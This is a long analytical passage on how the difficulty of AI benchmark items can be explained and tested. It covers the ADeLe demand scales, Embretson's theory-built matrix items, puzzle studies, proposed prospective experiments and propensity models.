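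Benchmark averages tend to hide failures on rarely mentioned facts. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) argue in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that existing evaluation practices obscure how models behave on such facts, where failures can be infrequent but serious.

Kandpal and colleagues found that models' accuracy depended less on how many relevant documents were in their training data when a search system gave them a relevant document to read. When a model can answer a question only with such a document, the item's knowledge demand explains why the model fails without it, and the rarity of the fact in the training data explains why the model didn't know it.

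The same reply is much less convincing for reasoning items. A shift of 2 requires no fact that a shift of 3 doesn't, so a difference in demand can't explain why GPT-4 fails on one and succeeds on the other. A defender of demand scales could say that GPT-4 had learned the common shifts as a table of letters, so they test GPT-4's knowledge but test reasoning in anyone who counts through the alphabet. That may well be true, but then the demand depends on what the model has already learned, and an annotator can't determine it from the item alone.

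## Can a theory of difficulty be tested by building new items?

Shift ciphers were a good test of rival explanations because researchers could change the size of the shift without changing the rest of the task. Researchers can test a theory of demand in the same way. They write down which features make an item harder and by how much, build items with chosen combinations of those features, and publish the difficulty they expect for each one before anyone attempts it. This prevents them from choosing different features afterwards to fit the results.

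### What withheld items can't show

The ADeLe researchers tested their assessor on items withheld from its training. This is a fair test of prediction, but the withheld items came from the same sorts of exams and benchmarks as the training items, so they combined demands in much the same ways. Olympiad problems, for example, tend to need a lot of both logical reasoning and mathematical knowledge.

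Suppose every item in a battery is either at level 2 on both the reasoning and knowledge scales or at level 4 on both, and a model passes 90% of the first group and 40% of the second. One theory attributes the failures to reasoning and another attributes them to knowledge. Both theories will predict results on the withheld items equally well, however many there are. To separate them, somebody would have to write an item at level 4 for reasoning and level 2 for knowledge, where the first theory predicts a 40% chance of success and the second predicts 90%.

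Tests for people have the same problem. Embretson points out that in existing matrix tests, the arrangement of the figures correlates with the number of rules. A regression on those items may therefore attribute difficulty to the rules when it comes from the arrangement, or the reverse.

### Embretson's generated matrices

Her remedy, published in 1998, is the *cognitive design system*. The researcher starts with a theory of how people solve an existing type of item, then writes new items in which the features are no longer correlated. If the features still predict difficulty, a computer can generate more items to specification.

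For the first stage, Embretson modelled the difficulty of Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices in two ways. One model used the number of rules and whether they were abstract, as Carpenter and colleagues had proposed. The other replaced both with memory load. Each model also included three features that affect how easily people can make out the figures:

- **Overlay:** one object lies on top of another.
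- **Fusion:** overlaid objects lose their separate borders.
- **Distortion:** the shape of an object changes between cells.

Next she wrote 30 *item structures*, blueprints that fix an item's rules but not its shapes. One structure has two progressions and one distribution of three. A test-maker could fill it with triangles, diamonds and circles, each containing a grid that turns from column to column and darkens from row to row, or with different objects. She filled each structure in five ways to make 150 items and, as far as possible, kept the relation between the right answer and the wrong options the same.

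Both models predicted the difficulty of the new items almost as well as that of Raven's, and they also predicted response times. The rules mattered much more than the drawing. The regression that Yang and Embretson report explained 61% of the variance in difficulty, and its typical error was 0.90 on the ability scale. With an error of that size, a person with a predicted 50% chance of success could actually have a 29% or 71% chance.

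The new items also exposed a mistake in the theory behind them. Carpenter and colleagues had ranked the five types of rule by complexity, with addition or subtraction in the middle. Yang and Embretson report that this rule didn't consistently belong there, because it could be either very easy or very difficult to spot.

A later analysis of 90 items, three from each structure, produced an equation for predicting the difficulty of items that nobody has tried:

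difficulty = −2.142 + 0.715 × number of rules + 0.784 × abstract − 0.748 × fusion − 0.373 × distortion

The last three features count as 1 if present and 0 if absent. A clearly drawn item with three rules, none of them abstract, has a predicted difficulty of almost exactly 0. Adding an abstract relationship raises it to 0.79. Embretson also gives an equation for the slope, and the two equations together imply that a person with an ability of 0 would solve the first item 50% of the time and the second 27%. This could prove wrong if the abstract item turned out to be no harder than the other, or far harder than predicted.

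But she estimated the weights from people's answers to these 90 items, so their predictions can be tested only on the next batch. When she wrote the chapter, nobody had tried out matrix items generated during a test. Her results are good evidence that she chose the right features of the rules, since she chose them before anyone had seen the new items, but weaker evidence for the particular weights.

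The weights for fusion and distortion call for caution because both are negative, whereas figures that are harder to make out should make an item harder. In the regression by Yang and Embretson, distortion had a positive weight of 0.507, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. The disagreement may have arisen because the way figures were drawn had not varied systematically within each structure, so its effects could still be mixed up with those of the rules.

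In 2002, K. A. Diehl and Embretson corrected this with a crossed design. They drew each of eight structures in the same eight ways, using four arrangements of the objects, each with and without fusion, which produced 64 items. The drawing affected difficulty and response time, but its effect was again minor compared with that of the rules. The features predicted difficulty about as well as they had in 1998.

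### Explaining an item and copying it

The analysis of the 90 items also gives some idea of how much the features leave out. Embretson compared several models of the same answers. The last column below, calculated from her figures, places each model on a scale from treating all the items as identical to fitting every item separately.

| What sets an item's difficulty and slope | Fitted numbers | −2 × log-likelihood | Share of possible improvement |
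|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all items are the same) | 2 | 31,382 | 0% |
| The five features | 12 | 28,523 | 48% |
| Which of the 30 structures it comes from | 60 | 26,152 | 88% |
| The item itself | 180 | 25,406 | 100% |

Two items with the same structure were usually about equally hard, even when their shapes differed. A test-maker can therefore produce a new item of roughly known difficulty by putting new shapes into an existing structure. But the five features achieve only about half of the possible improvement in fit, so the structures must also differ in ways the theory doesn't describe. The gap in fit between the model with 60 numbers and the one with 12 is far too large to be due to chance, even though the larger model will always fit better.

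Copying a question can preserve its difficulty even if nobody knows why the question is hard. In another 2002 study, which Embretson describes, Bejar and colleagues took mathematics questions from the GRE, an American admissions test for graduate study, and changed the characters, settings and numbers. The copies were very similar to the originals in difficulty and response time. People's scores on the copies also agreed with their official GRE scores about as well as scores from two official tests agree with each other. Such copies are very useful to a testing company. The GSM-Symbolic templates copy questions in the same way.

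In *General Fluid/Inductive Reasoning Battery for a High-Ability Population*, Kyllonen, Hartman and colleagues (2019) generated reasoning items at chosen levels of difficulty, using item models that had already worked elsewhere. They still needed two studies of people's answers to calibrate the items before they could assemble matching test forms for a third study.

Building items from a theory takes much more work than copying existing ones, which may be why it is still unusual. Embretson estimates that 30% to 50% of conventionally written items fail their trials, often for unclear reasons. Yet according to *Educational Measurement* (2026), a standard handbook, many recommendations for more principled test design are still not common practice.

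### Puzzles that grow

Puzzles look like ideal material for testing a theory of difficulty in AI. A computer can generate as many as researchers want, set their size with a single number and check the answers. *The Illusion of Thinking* used the Tower of Hanoi and three others:

- In Checker Jumping, two sets of pieces change places.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.
- In River Crossing, a group has to cross in a small boat, and some of its members can't be left together.

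Models with and without a long chain of thought did about equally well on the smallest puzzles. Those with one did better on somewhat larger puzzles, but both kinds failed on even larger ones. The chains of thought became longer as the puzzles grew, up to the size where the models using them began to fail.

Some of the largest puzzles were impossible to pass, however well a model reasoned. A model that needs 10 tokens for each move and can write at most 64,000 tokens in one answer has room for 6,400 moves. That is enough for a Tower of Hanoi with 12 disks, which takes 4,095 moves, but not for one with 13, which takes 8,191. Critics also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Under the puzzle's rules, six pairs can't get across in a boat that holds three, though five can. Neither objection explains the failures on puzzles that have a solution short enough to write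 out.

The ADeLe researchers attribute these failures mainly to volume. But in the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, their ratings of the puzzles also vary widely for atypicality, attention and verbal comprehension. River Crossing also demands mind modelling, because the solver has to keep track of which characters are compatible. The effects of these demands are hard to separate here too, and the researchers rated the puzzles after the failures were already famous. Volume is a plausible cause, but the ratings alone can't establish it.

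A better comparison would keep the number of moves nearly constant. Eight Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 7 disks take 1,016 moves, and one puzzle with 10 disks takes 1,023. If the number of moves explains the failures, a model should complete the set of eight about as often as the single large puzzle. If the model fails because it has trouble managing nested goals, as Carpenter and colleagues would expect, the large puzzle should be harder. The output limit would affect both tasks equally. The researchers would need to vary the starting and finishing pegs of the small puzzles, or the model could solve the first one and copy its answer seven times.

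OMEGA, a large collection of mathematics problems, comes closer to changing one demand at a time. Part of it compares problems that resemble those used in training with problems that don't. The ADeLe researchers report that the two sets have almost the same ratings except that the unfamiliar problems are more atypical, and they attribute the models' lower success on those problems to this difference. This is better evidence than the puzzles provide, but the researchers made the comparison after the results were known. Each scale also has only six levels, so two sets with the same ratings could still differ somewhat in the reasoning they require.

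### Aiming at a difficulty without a theory

Producing hard questions doesn't require knowing what makes them hard. In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-Based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to the results of 183 language models on more than 78,000 questions from 22 datasets. The fitted abilities and difficulties predicted held-out results with an average AUROC of 0.83. This is close to the figure for demand ratings on familiar tasks, but the two aren't comparable because other models had already answered each of these questions.

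Truong and colleagues use the difficulties for *adaptive testing*, in which each new question depends on how well the model has done so far. In a trial with Llama-3.1-8B, which was not used in the calibration, adaptive testing estimated the model's ability more accurately than the same number of randomly chosen questions did.

With enough calibrated questions, researchers could also train a language model to write new ones at a requested difficulty. Even if the questions requested at difficulty 1.5 had difficulties near 1.5, one might be hard because it concerns an obscure treaty and another because it needs a long calculation. The model's success would not favour any theory of why the questions are hard, because it would only have learned what hard questions look like.

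Adding a cognitive label to each question doesn't solve this if the benchmark's design links the label to difficulty. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that gives every question a level from Bloom's taxonomy and a label of easy, medium or hard, but allows only certain combinations. For example, questions that test recall must be easy, and questions that require analysis must be medium or hard. The final benchmark contains only hard questions at the higher Bloom levels, because the easier ones didn't separate the models well enough.

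That is a reasonable way to rank strong models, but it can't show whether analysis is harder than recall, because the designers excluded hard recall questions. Such questions exist, since models often fail to recall facts that appear in few documents. Embretson's approach would be to write recall and analysis questions at every level of obscurity and see which feature affected difficulty more.

### Does a generated item have the level someone asked for?

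A language model can write thousands of items at specified levels, which would make prospective tests much cheaper. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, da Silva and Eicher (2026) used DeepSeek-V4-Flash to write 12,702 reading questions about 559 articles. They asked for up to four questions per article at each of six levels, L0 to L5. The answer to an L0 question is a simple category such as "not stated", while L5 questions ask about the purpose or central argument of the whole article.

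A program then checked the form of the questions. For instance, an L4 question had to cite at least two supporting paragraphs. The program couldn't check whether a reader needed more than one, so da Silva and Eicher treat the levels as intended rather than confirmed. They later had language models extract evidence about each item and reassigned the levels with a fixed rule. Their main findings by level stayed the same.

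The study measures how much worse models do when the article is in another language but the question and answer stay in English. One hypothesis was that this gap would widen at deeper levels of comprehension. The table shows the gap in scores standardized within each level.

| Level | L0 | L1 | L2 | L3 | L4 | L5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | 0.071 | 0.746 | 0.807 | 0.726 | 0.475 | 0.350 |

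The gap was largest for questions about what the text plainly says and smaller for those about its overall meaning. A straight line through all six points still rises slightly, by 0.014 per level, but da Silva and Eicher caution that this average doesn't mean steady growth. Without L0, the line falls by 0.11 per level. L0 also has a different answer format and scoring method, which could be why its gap is so small.

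The results therefore went against the simple idea that changing the language hurts performance more on deeper questions. They don't show whether deeper questions are harder, because an L5 question could be harder than an L1 question in every language and still have a smaller gap between languages.

da Silva and Eicher also warn that questions written by language models often miss the requested level or cluster at the lower ones. One of the two studies they cite is by Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*. GPT-4o and a panel of doctors each wrote 100 questions for an emergency medicine exam in Hong Kong, and specialists classified them with Bloom's taxonomy.

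| What the question requires | GPT-4o | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | 47 | 28 |
| Understand | 37 | 28 |
| Apply | 13 | 26 |
| Analyse | 3 | 18 |

This is weaker support for the warning than it first appears, because nobody had asked GPT-4o for questions at the higher levels. It only tended to write simple questions when left to choose the level. The specialists also knew who had written each question, which may have influenced their judgments.

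The exam results suggest that GPT-4o's questions were easier. The 24 doctors who took both tests got 78% of GPT-4o's questions right, compared with 69% of the human-written ones, even though they took the GPT-4o test three weeks earlier and so had less time to study for it. But easier questions are not necessarily at a lower Bloom level.

*From Memorization to Creation* (2026) proposes a more direct check. Its framework sets a target Bloom level for every question, then measures whether the finished question stays at that level and, if not, how far it shifts. A test of a difficulty theory needs a similar check, because if an item meant to require level 4 reasoning requires only level 2, high model scores on it aren't evidence against the theory.

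### A prospective test of the demand scales

ADeLe's items all come from existing benchmarks, and the researchers rated them afterwards. In the supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, they acknowledge that items at level 4 or 5 for reasoning are hard to design without raising other demands, although they found a few in the battery. They recommend building new items at the missing levels of reasoning while keeping the extraneous dimensions constant. Later work with the rubrics, including *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* and that of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, also uses them to rate items.

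A first test could concentrate on logical reasoning, using two versions of a seating puzzle. In the simple version, the clues place six people one at a time, such as "Ana is in the first seat" and "Ben is immediately to her right." The harder version has the same people, number of clues and answer options, but the clues are conditional, such as "If Ana is at an end, then Ben sits beside Cal." The solver has to try several arrangements and reject the ones that lead to a contradiction. The simple version should be at about level 2 for logical reasoning and the harder one at about level 4. A program would confirm that every puzzle has exactly one answer, so that no model could fail because the puzzle was impossible.

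The two versions may still differ in volume, because trying arrangements takes time. Each pair therefore needs a control puzzle that is simple but has enough extra people and clues to take about as long as the hard one. The researchers could time a few people on each kind of puzzle to set the control's length.

Next, at least three people who wrote neither the puzzles nor the rubrics would rate every version on all 18 scales, without knowing its intended level. A language model that isn't being tested could rate them too. The researchers would keep a set only if the hard version was two levels above the others on logical reasoning and the versions matched on the remaining scales, apart from the planned difference in volume. They would discard the rest before any tested model saw them, and report how many. If almost every set failed because abstraction rose with logical reasoning, that would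 also be a finding, since two scales that nobody can separate may measure the same demand.

The researchers would then publish a prediction for each model, based on its existing characteristic curve. A model with a logical reasoning ability of 4 and a slope of 1 should solve 88% of the simple puzzles and 50% of the hard ones. With 200 sets, the standard error of the difference would be about 4 percentage points, so a real drop of 38 points would be easy to detect. The characteristic curves come from items that also made other demands, so all the new puzzles might be somewhat easier than predicted, and the difference between the versions matters most.

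The researchers should derive predictions from rival explanations at the same time. For example, they could use a single question to have GPT-4o rate each puzzle's overall difficulty, then convert those ratings into expected success rates in the same way.

Testing a single model can't show whether the items need separate abilities. To find out, the researchers would write a second group of items that vary only in knowledge, such as short factual questions in natural science at levels 2 and 4, and test models with different strengths. The predictions below are for two invented models. Model A has an ability of 5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, Model B has the reverse, and every slope is 1.

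| Item | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, level 2 | 73% | 95% |
| Reasoning, level 4 | 27% | 73% |
| Knowledge, level 2 | 95% | 73% |
| Knowledge, level 4 | 73% | 27% |

At level 4, Model A should do much better on knowledge items than on reasoning items, and Model B should do the opposite. A single difficulty scale can't predict this, because it ranks the items in the same order for both models.

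Llama-3.1-405B and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model would be good candidates, because their ability profiles suggest different strengths despite similar averages. The strongest current models would probably solve too many level 4 puzzles for the test to be informative. The test should also include several other models from the original study, so that the result doesn't depend on one pair.

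The researchers should also say in advance which results would count against the theory:

- If models with a large predicted drop solve the hard puzzles as often as the simple ones, the logical reasoning ratings don't describe what makes these puzzles difficult for them.
- If success falls just as far on the long, simple puzzles, volume is the better explanation.
- If both models find the same kind of item harder, their separate ability scores add little to a general measure of difficulty.
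- If success falls in the right places but by very different amounts from those predicted, the scales may put items in the right order without a level meaning the same thing from one set of items to another.

A success with seating puzzles might depend on something peculiar to them. The researchers should therefore repeat the test with a second kind of logic problem, such as working out which moves are legal in an invented game, and keep the predictions they made from the original curves.

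## Are demand profiles explanations or labels?

The preprint of *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* claims that its method, ADeLe, allows *causal* explanation. In its example with four abilities, the system fails because its second ability (2) is below what the item demands (4). The preprint also suggests asking counterfactual questions, such as what would happen if that ability rose or the item demanded less of it.

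"The rope snapped because it was too weak" has the same form. If the snapping is our only evidence of weakness, the sentence explains nothing. It's informative if we already knew that the rope could hold 50 kg but not 70 kg, and the load was 80 kg. We could then have predicted the break and known that a 40 kg load was safe. To explain a failed item this way, we need an ability measured on other items and a demand rated without looking at the results. We also need evidence that changing either the ability or the demand would change the outcome.

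ADeLe's own authors wrote much of the published commentary on it. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, by one of them, acknowledges the writer's likely bias. The main objections come from test theory and from caveats in the ADeLe paper.

### Inferring an ability from the failures it explains

The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* contains an example of the circularity problem. Suppose people and GPT-4o both put ten items at level 3, and the model being tested passes five of them. The researchers would say the results are mixed because the model's ability is close to the demand. But an ability of 3 means the model passes about half the items at level 3, so this explanation only restates the result.

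The best reply is that researchers can estimate an ability from one set of items and use it to predict results on another. Researchers partly do this in the held-out tests, so the demand ratings are more than labels given to failures afterwards.

The random forest doesn't use the models' abilities, so its success doesn't test the claim that a particular ability was too low. The algebraic assessor does use them, but they are estimated from the same battery as the results it predicts. The researchers could fix this without writing new items by estimating each model's abilities from ten of the benchmarks and using the formula to predict its results on the other ten.

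Individual items can't settle whether demand profiles are explanations or labels, because an explanation can be found for any result. One question in the supplement is about how a student should serve legal papers on a university in another state. People and GPT-4o both rated it level 5 for knowledge of the social sciences, but GPT-4o answered it correctly. The researchers suggest that either both ratings are wrong or something outside their scales affected the result. GPT-4o failed another question, which people and the model had both rated level 3 for everyday knowledge, and the researchers suggest that a different demand may have been close to the model's limit.

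Neither result contradicts the theory. A model with an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 1 should still pass about a third of level 5 items. But if the theory is compatible with any single result, only success rates over many items can count against it.

The second question suggests a simpler explanation. It asks which post the Estonian politician Siim Kallas held after he was foreign minister. The accompanying passage gives no dates for his ministerial posts, so nobody could work out the answer from it.

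### Is a demand level just difficulty?

A demand level already includes a judgement of how hard the item is, which is an objection to using it to explain difficulty. The best reply is that the judgement is about difficulty for people. Different items could have been hard for models, so it is a finding about models that success fell with demand on 17 of the 18 scales. But this finding supports the explanation that models fail at what people find hard as much as the explanation that a particular model lacks logical reasoning.

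Another objection is that the annotator is itself a language model. Replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 barely changed the predictions, and both models mostly agreed with people, so the ratings are unlikely to reflect quirks of GPT-4o. But the models and the people may all share an impression of which items look hard, and that impression could predict failures without identifying their cause.

On new benchmarks, the demand ratings did only slightly better than a single question about difficulty. But an overall score like AUROC may be a poor measure of what the extra scales add, because most of the score comes from separating hard items from easy ones, which a single scale can do.

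A single scale can't tell us which of two equally good models will fail an item. In the Rasch model, if exactly one of models A and B passes, the odds that it was A are:

odds = exp(ability of A − ability of B)

Comparing two models on the same items cancels out the items' difficulty. Llama-3.1-405B and the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model have almost the same average on ADeLe. If only difficulty mattered, then among the items that just one of them passes, each model should pass about half, whatever the items require. If Llama instead usually passed the ones that mainly need knowledge and DeepSeek the ones that mainly need reasoning, the separate scales would explain something that difficulty can't.

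The researchers already have the data for this test. They would need to compare items with the same overall difficulty rating, because one model's success may fall faster than the other's as items get harder.

Some of the ratings that predict best are also doubtful as causes of difficulty. The most important rating on average was for calibrating knowns and unknowns. For the DeepSeek models, its importance was 0.143, compared with 0.082 for the next rating, unguessability. Yet on most ADeLe items, a model that says "I don't know" scores zero, just like one that confidently gives a wrong answer. Recognizing uncertainty might help indirectly by prompting a model to check its work. But it's at least as plausible that GPT-4o gives high ratings on this scale to questions that look hard for any reason.

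### How many abilities are there?

Because the scales are correlated, six of the 19 ratings predict success on new benchmarks almost as well as the full set. The best argument for keeping all the scales is that the most useful ratings differ between model families, and that not every taxonomy works. This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that each scale corresponds to a separate ability.

Language models can be "jagged", meaning much better at some things than others, even if factor analysis finds only one to three factors in many models' scores. The *ADELE technical blog* argues that these findings are inconsistent, but factor analysis describes how models differ *from each other*. Suppose every model's knowledge is two levels above its spatial reasoning, and models differ only in their overall strength. Each model will have a jagged profile, but factor analysis will find a single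 factor. Finding one factor therefore doesn't show that models have only one ability.

The single factor may reflect model size rather than an ability. Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that this is often true of capabilities researchers extract in this way. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so size dominates the correlations. Kearns proposes a statistical model in which size influences capabilities, and capabilities influence benchmark scores, with some measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, it fits better relative to its complexity than an ordinary factor model does, and it has no dominant factor that tracks size. It also predicts scores on held-out benchmarks better than a method based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

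ADeLe's abilities can't become proxies for model size in the same way, because the rubrics fix their meaning in advance. But its knowledge abilities depend mostly on size, so "the model failed because it lacks knowledge of natural science" may often add little to "the model failed because it is small". The knowledge scales would add more if they could predict which of several models of the same size would fail a given item.

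In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) describe the evidence that claims about abilities need. They had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same paper agreed only moderately (kappa = 0.52).

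GSM8K's makers say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. In their review, Bean and colleagues recommend rating how much of each skill every problem needs, with ratings like ADeLe's. Their endorsement of this approach isn't entirely independent, since Bean also led the *Scales++* study, which uses the ADeLe scales.

They also ask for evidence that ratings alone can't provide. If a reasoning test requires knowledge, its makers should test that knowledge separately and adjust the scores. They should also check whether errors come from a lack of the intended ability or from something else, and compare the results with those of similar tests. ADeLe defines its constructs more explicitly than most benchmarks do, but its researchers have done much less of this work.

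### A need without a mechanism

A DeLeAn rating describes what an item requires but not how a model meets that requirement, so it falls short of construct representation in Embretson's sense. Carpenter and colleagues could use BETTERAVEN to show how an extra rule led to a wrong answer, but an ADeLe profile doesn't describe how a model with a reasoning ability of 3 goes wrong at level 4.

A defender of demand profiles can reply that useful explanations often leave out the mechanism. An engineer can explain a bridge's collapse by its load and its strength without describing how the cracks spread through the steel. A user choosing between two models may only need to know which one is likely to succeed at the task.

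This is a fair reply when the same property explains many different results. The strength of steel, for example, limits a bridge's load whoever drives across it. But a model may solve one level 4 item by reasoning and another by recognizing a familiar pattern, as GPT-4 seems to have done with the common shift ciphers. One number for its "logical reasoning" would then combine two processes that could fail under different conditions. Accurate predictions on held-out items can't rule this out if those items contain the same mixture of familiar and unfamiliar problems.

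### Results that would contradict the theory

The claim about causes becomes testable if it says what should happen when an ability changes. Consider an invented model with an ability of 3 in both reasoning and knowledge, where training raises its reasoning to 4 and leaves its knowledge the same. If an item requires both abilities, we can multiply the chances of meeting each demand, as Embretson's multicomponent models do. With a slope of 2, the theory predicts these success rates:

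| Reasoning demand | Knowledge demand | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 96% | 98% |
| 4 | 1 | 12% | 49% |
| 1 | 4 | 12% | 12% |
| 4 | 4 | 1% | 6% |

The third row matters most, because a large improvement there would contradict the theory. Better reasoning shouldn't help with items the model fails for lack of knowledge. The last row shows that the model may not improve much on items that demand a lot of reasoning either, if they also require knowledge it doesn't have.

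These predictions depend on how the abilities combine. If strengths can compensate for weaknesses, the log odds of success depend on the sum of the gaps between abilities and demands. Success on the third kind of item would then rise from 88% to 98%, a result that would contradict the version of the theory without compensation. The ADeLe researchers' example and their best-performing formula use different rules for combining abilities. Until they choose one, it isn't clear which results would count against their theory.

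Real training rarely changes only one ability. Researchers could allow for this by using half of the benchmarks to estimate the model's profile before and after training, then predicting which kinds of item in the other half would improve. If the model's estimated knowledge had not changed but knowledge-heavy items improved as much as the rest, the profile would not explain the improvement.

The theory also implies that reducing a demand the model already meets comfortably should make almost no difference, and neither should rewording an item without changing its profile. Zhou and colleagues report a possible counterexample, a model that solved "3913 + 92 =" but failed "Add 3913 and 92". The supplement to *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* acknowledges that two similar wordings would usually get the same ratings even if a model answers them differently,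 and treats this as a source of unpredictability. That's reasonable if the effects of wording are random, but if one wording is consistently harder, the profile omits a cause of difficulty.

### Advice matched to an item's demands

In August 2026, Scoville and colleagues published the study that comes closest to an experiment on these causes. They wanted to improve models' answers by directing the models' reasoning towards whatever a problem still required. In their system, a model first rates the problem from 0 to 5 on 16 scales and keeps the four highest. It then works through up to 12 rounds, in each of which it reviews its progress, estimates how much of each demand remains, and chooses the next step.

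The system also gives short advice for the scales with the most remaining demand. For quantitative reasoning, the advice is to define the quantities, equations and units before calculating. For logical reasoning, it is to state the premises and check each case. When the remaining demands are higher, the system also gives instructions to work more carefully.

The researchers tested three models on mathematics, science and coding problems. In one comparison, they removed the ratings and the matching advice, kept the rounds of review, and always asked for maximum effort. The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks. Meta-Reasoner is a rival system that chooses between reasoning strategies.

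| Method | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 66.7% | 55.8% | 48.9% |
| Chain of thought | 69.9% | 70.0% | 68.2% |
| Meta-Reasoner (dynamic version) | 81.8% | 77.1% | 69.4% |
| Demand steering without the demands | 83.9% | 78.7% | 70.9% |
| Full demand steering | 84.2% | 79.2% | 71.8% |

The full system improves on direct answers by an average of 21.3 percentage points, but 20.7 of those points remain when the demands are removed. Nearly all the benefit therefore comes from working in rounds and checking the results. Across 18 model-benchmark pairs, the full system did better than the version without demands in nine, worse in eight and equally well in one.

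The full system's small lead also depends heavily on AIME, a mathematics competition. The system solved four more of the 60 AIME problems than the version with no demand information when both used GPT-5.4, and two more when both used Claude. Without AIME, that version would have been slightly ahead with both models. The most consistent evidence that demand information helps comes from the hard coding problems, where the full system led by one or two points with all three models.

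This is weak evidence that demand ratings help, but it isn't strong evidence against the theory. Advising a model to state its premises may not give it a reasoning ability it lacks, so even correct ratings might not improve its answers. Removing the demands also changed how much effort the system requested, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. And the model gave its ratings on all 16 scales in a single prompt, with one-line definitions instead of DeLeAn's detailed levels and examples.

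Scoville and colleagues didn't test whether advice has to match a problem's demands to help. A better experiment would give every problem the same amount of advice, but sometimes give advice meant for a different demand. A logic problem might come with advice about spatial reasoning, for example. If mismatched advice worked just as well, the benefit would come from having any advice at all.

One of their examples also suggests that the estimates of remaining demand can follow a model's confidence. Gemini was trying to find the fewest moves needed to swap two pieces on a network. It chose a well-known algorithm that didn't fit the problem, and its estimates of the remaining demand fell almost to zero, even though the amount of work left hadn't changed. The estimates rose again only after it found a case where the algorithm failed.

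### When more is not better

The study of propensities by Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, from February 2026, extends the scheme to tendencies that a system can have too much of. Each item has a lower and an upper limit, with an ideal band between them:

P(success) = constant × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (propensity − lower limit))) × 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (upper limit − propensity)))

The constant makes the chance of success 100% in the middle of the band, and the slope is steeper for narrower bands. One of their items, a choice between three bets, has a band from −3 to 1 on a scale of risk aversion. With their standard settings, a system at −1 would always choose correctly, one at 1 about 54% of the time, and one at 3 about 4% of the time. If the upper limit is infinite, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model, so an ability is the special case of a property that a system can't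 have too much of.

The bands have an intuitive meaning. Suppose a system that prefers red has to choose the pot containing more money. If the red pot has $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red could make it choose wrongly, but if the blue pot has $200, only a strong preference would.

The extra limit also makes it easier to explain a failure after the fact, since the system could have had too little or too much of the propensity. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4.1 set the limits from written rubrics, without using the systems' results.

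They also deliberately changed the property they were measuring, which the ADeLe study didn't do. They instructed 12 models to behave in a more or less biased way, at seven levels from −3 to 3, and estimated each model's propensity from its choices. They did this for colour preference, risk aversion, introversion and the tendency to answer beyond one's knowledge. The estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the instructed levels in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the main exception, with only four of the 12 models reaching that correlation.

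This is better causal evidence than a correlation between existing models, although the test is easy to pass. The researchers designed the items so that biased systems would choose particular answers, then told the models to be biased.

Ordinary benchmarks provide a harder test. The researchers added ratings for three propensities to the 18 demand ratings and predicted results on six benchmarks from ADeLe. On familiar benchmarks, the average AUROC rose by only 0.0015, which could easily be due to chance. On held-out benchmarks it rose by 0.019, and predictions improved for 10 of the 12 models. The reported p-value of 0.007 probably overstates the evidence, because the models came from only four families and all answered the same items.

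The assessors in this test used the items' propensity ratings but not measurements of the models' propensities. A rating for introversion might improve predictions about a law school admission test simply by helping identify the type of question. To show that a model's tendencies caused its failures, the researchers would have to shift those tendencies and correctly predict which answers on these ordinary benchmarks would change.
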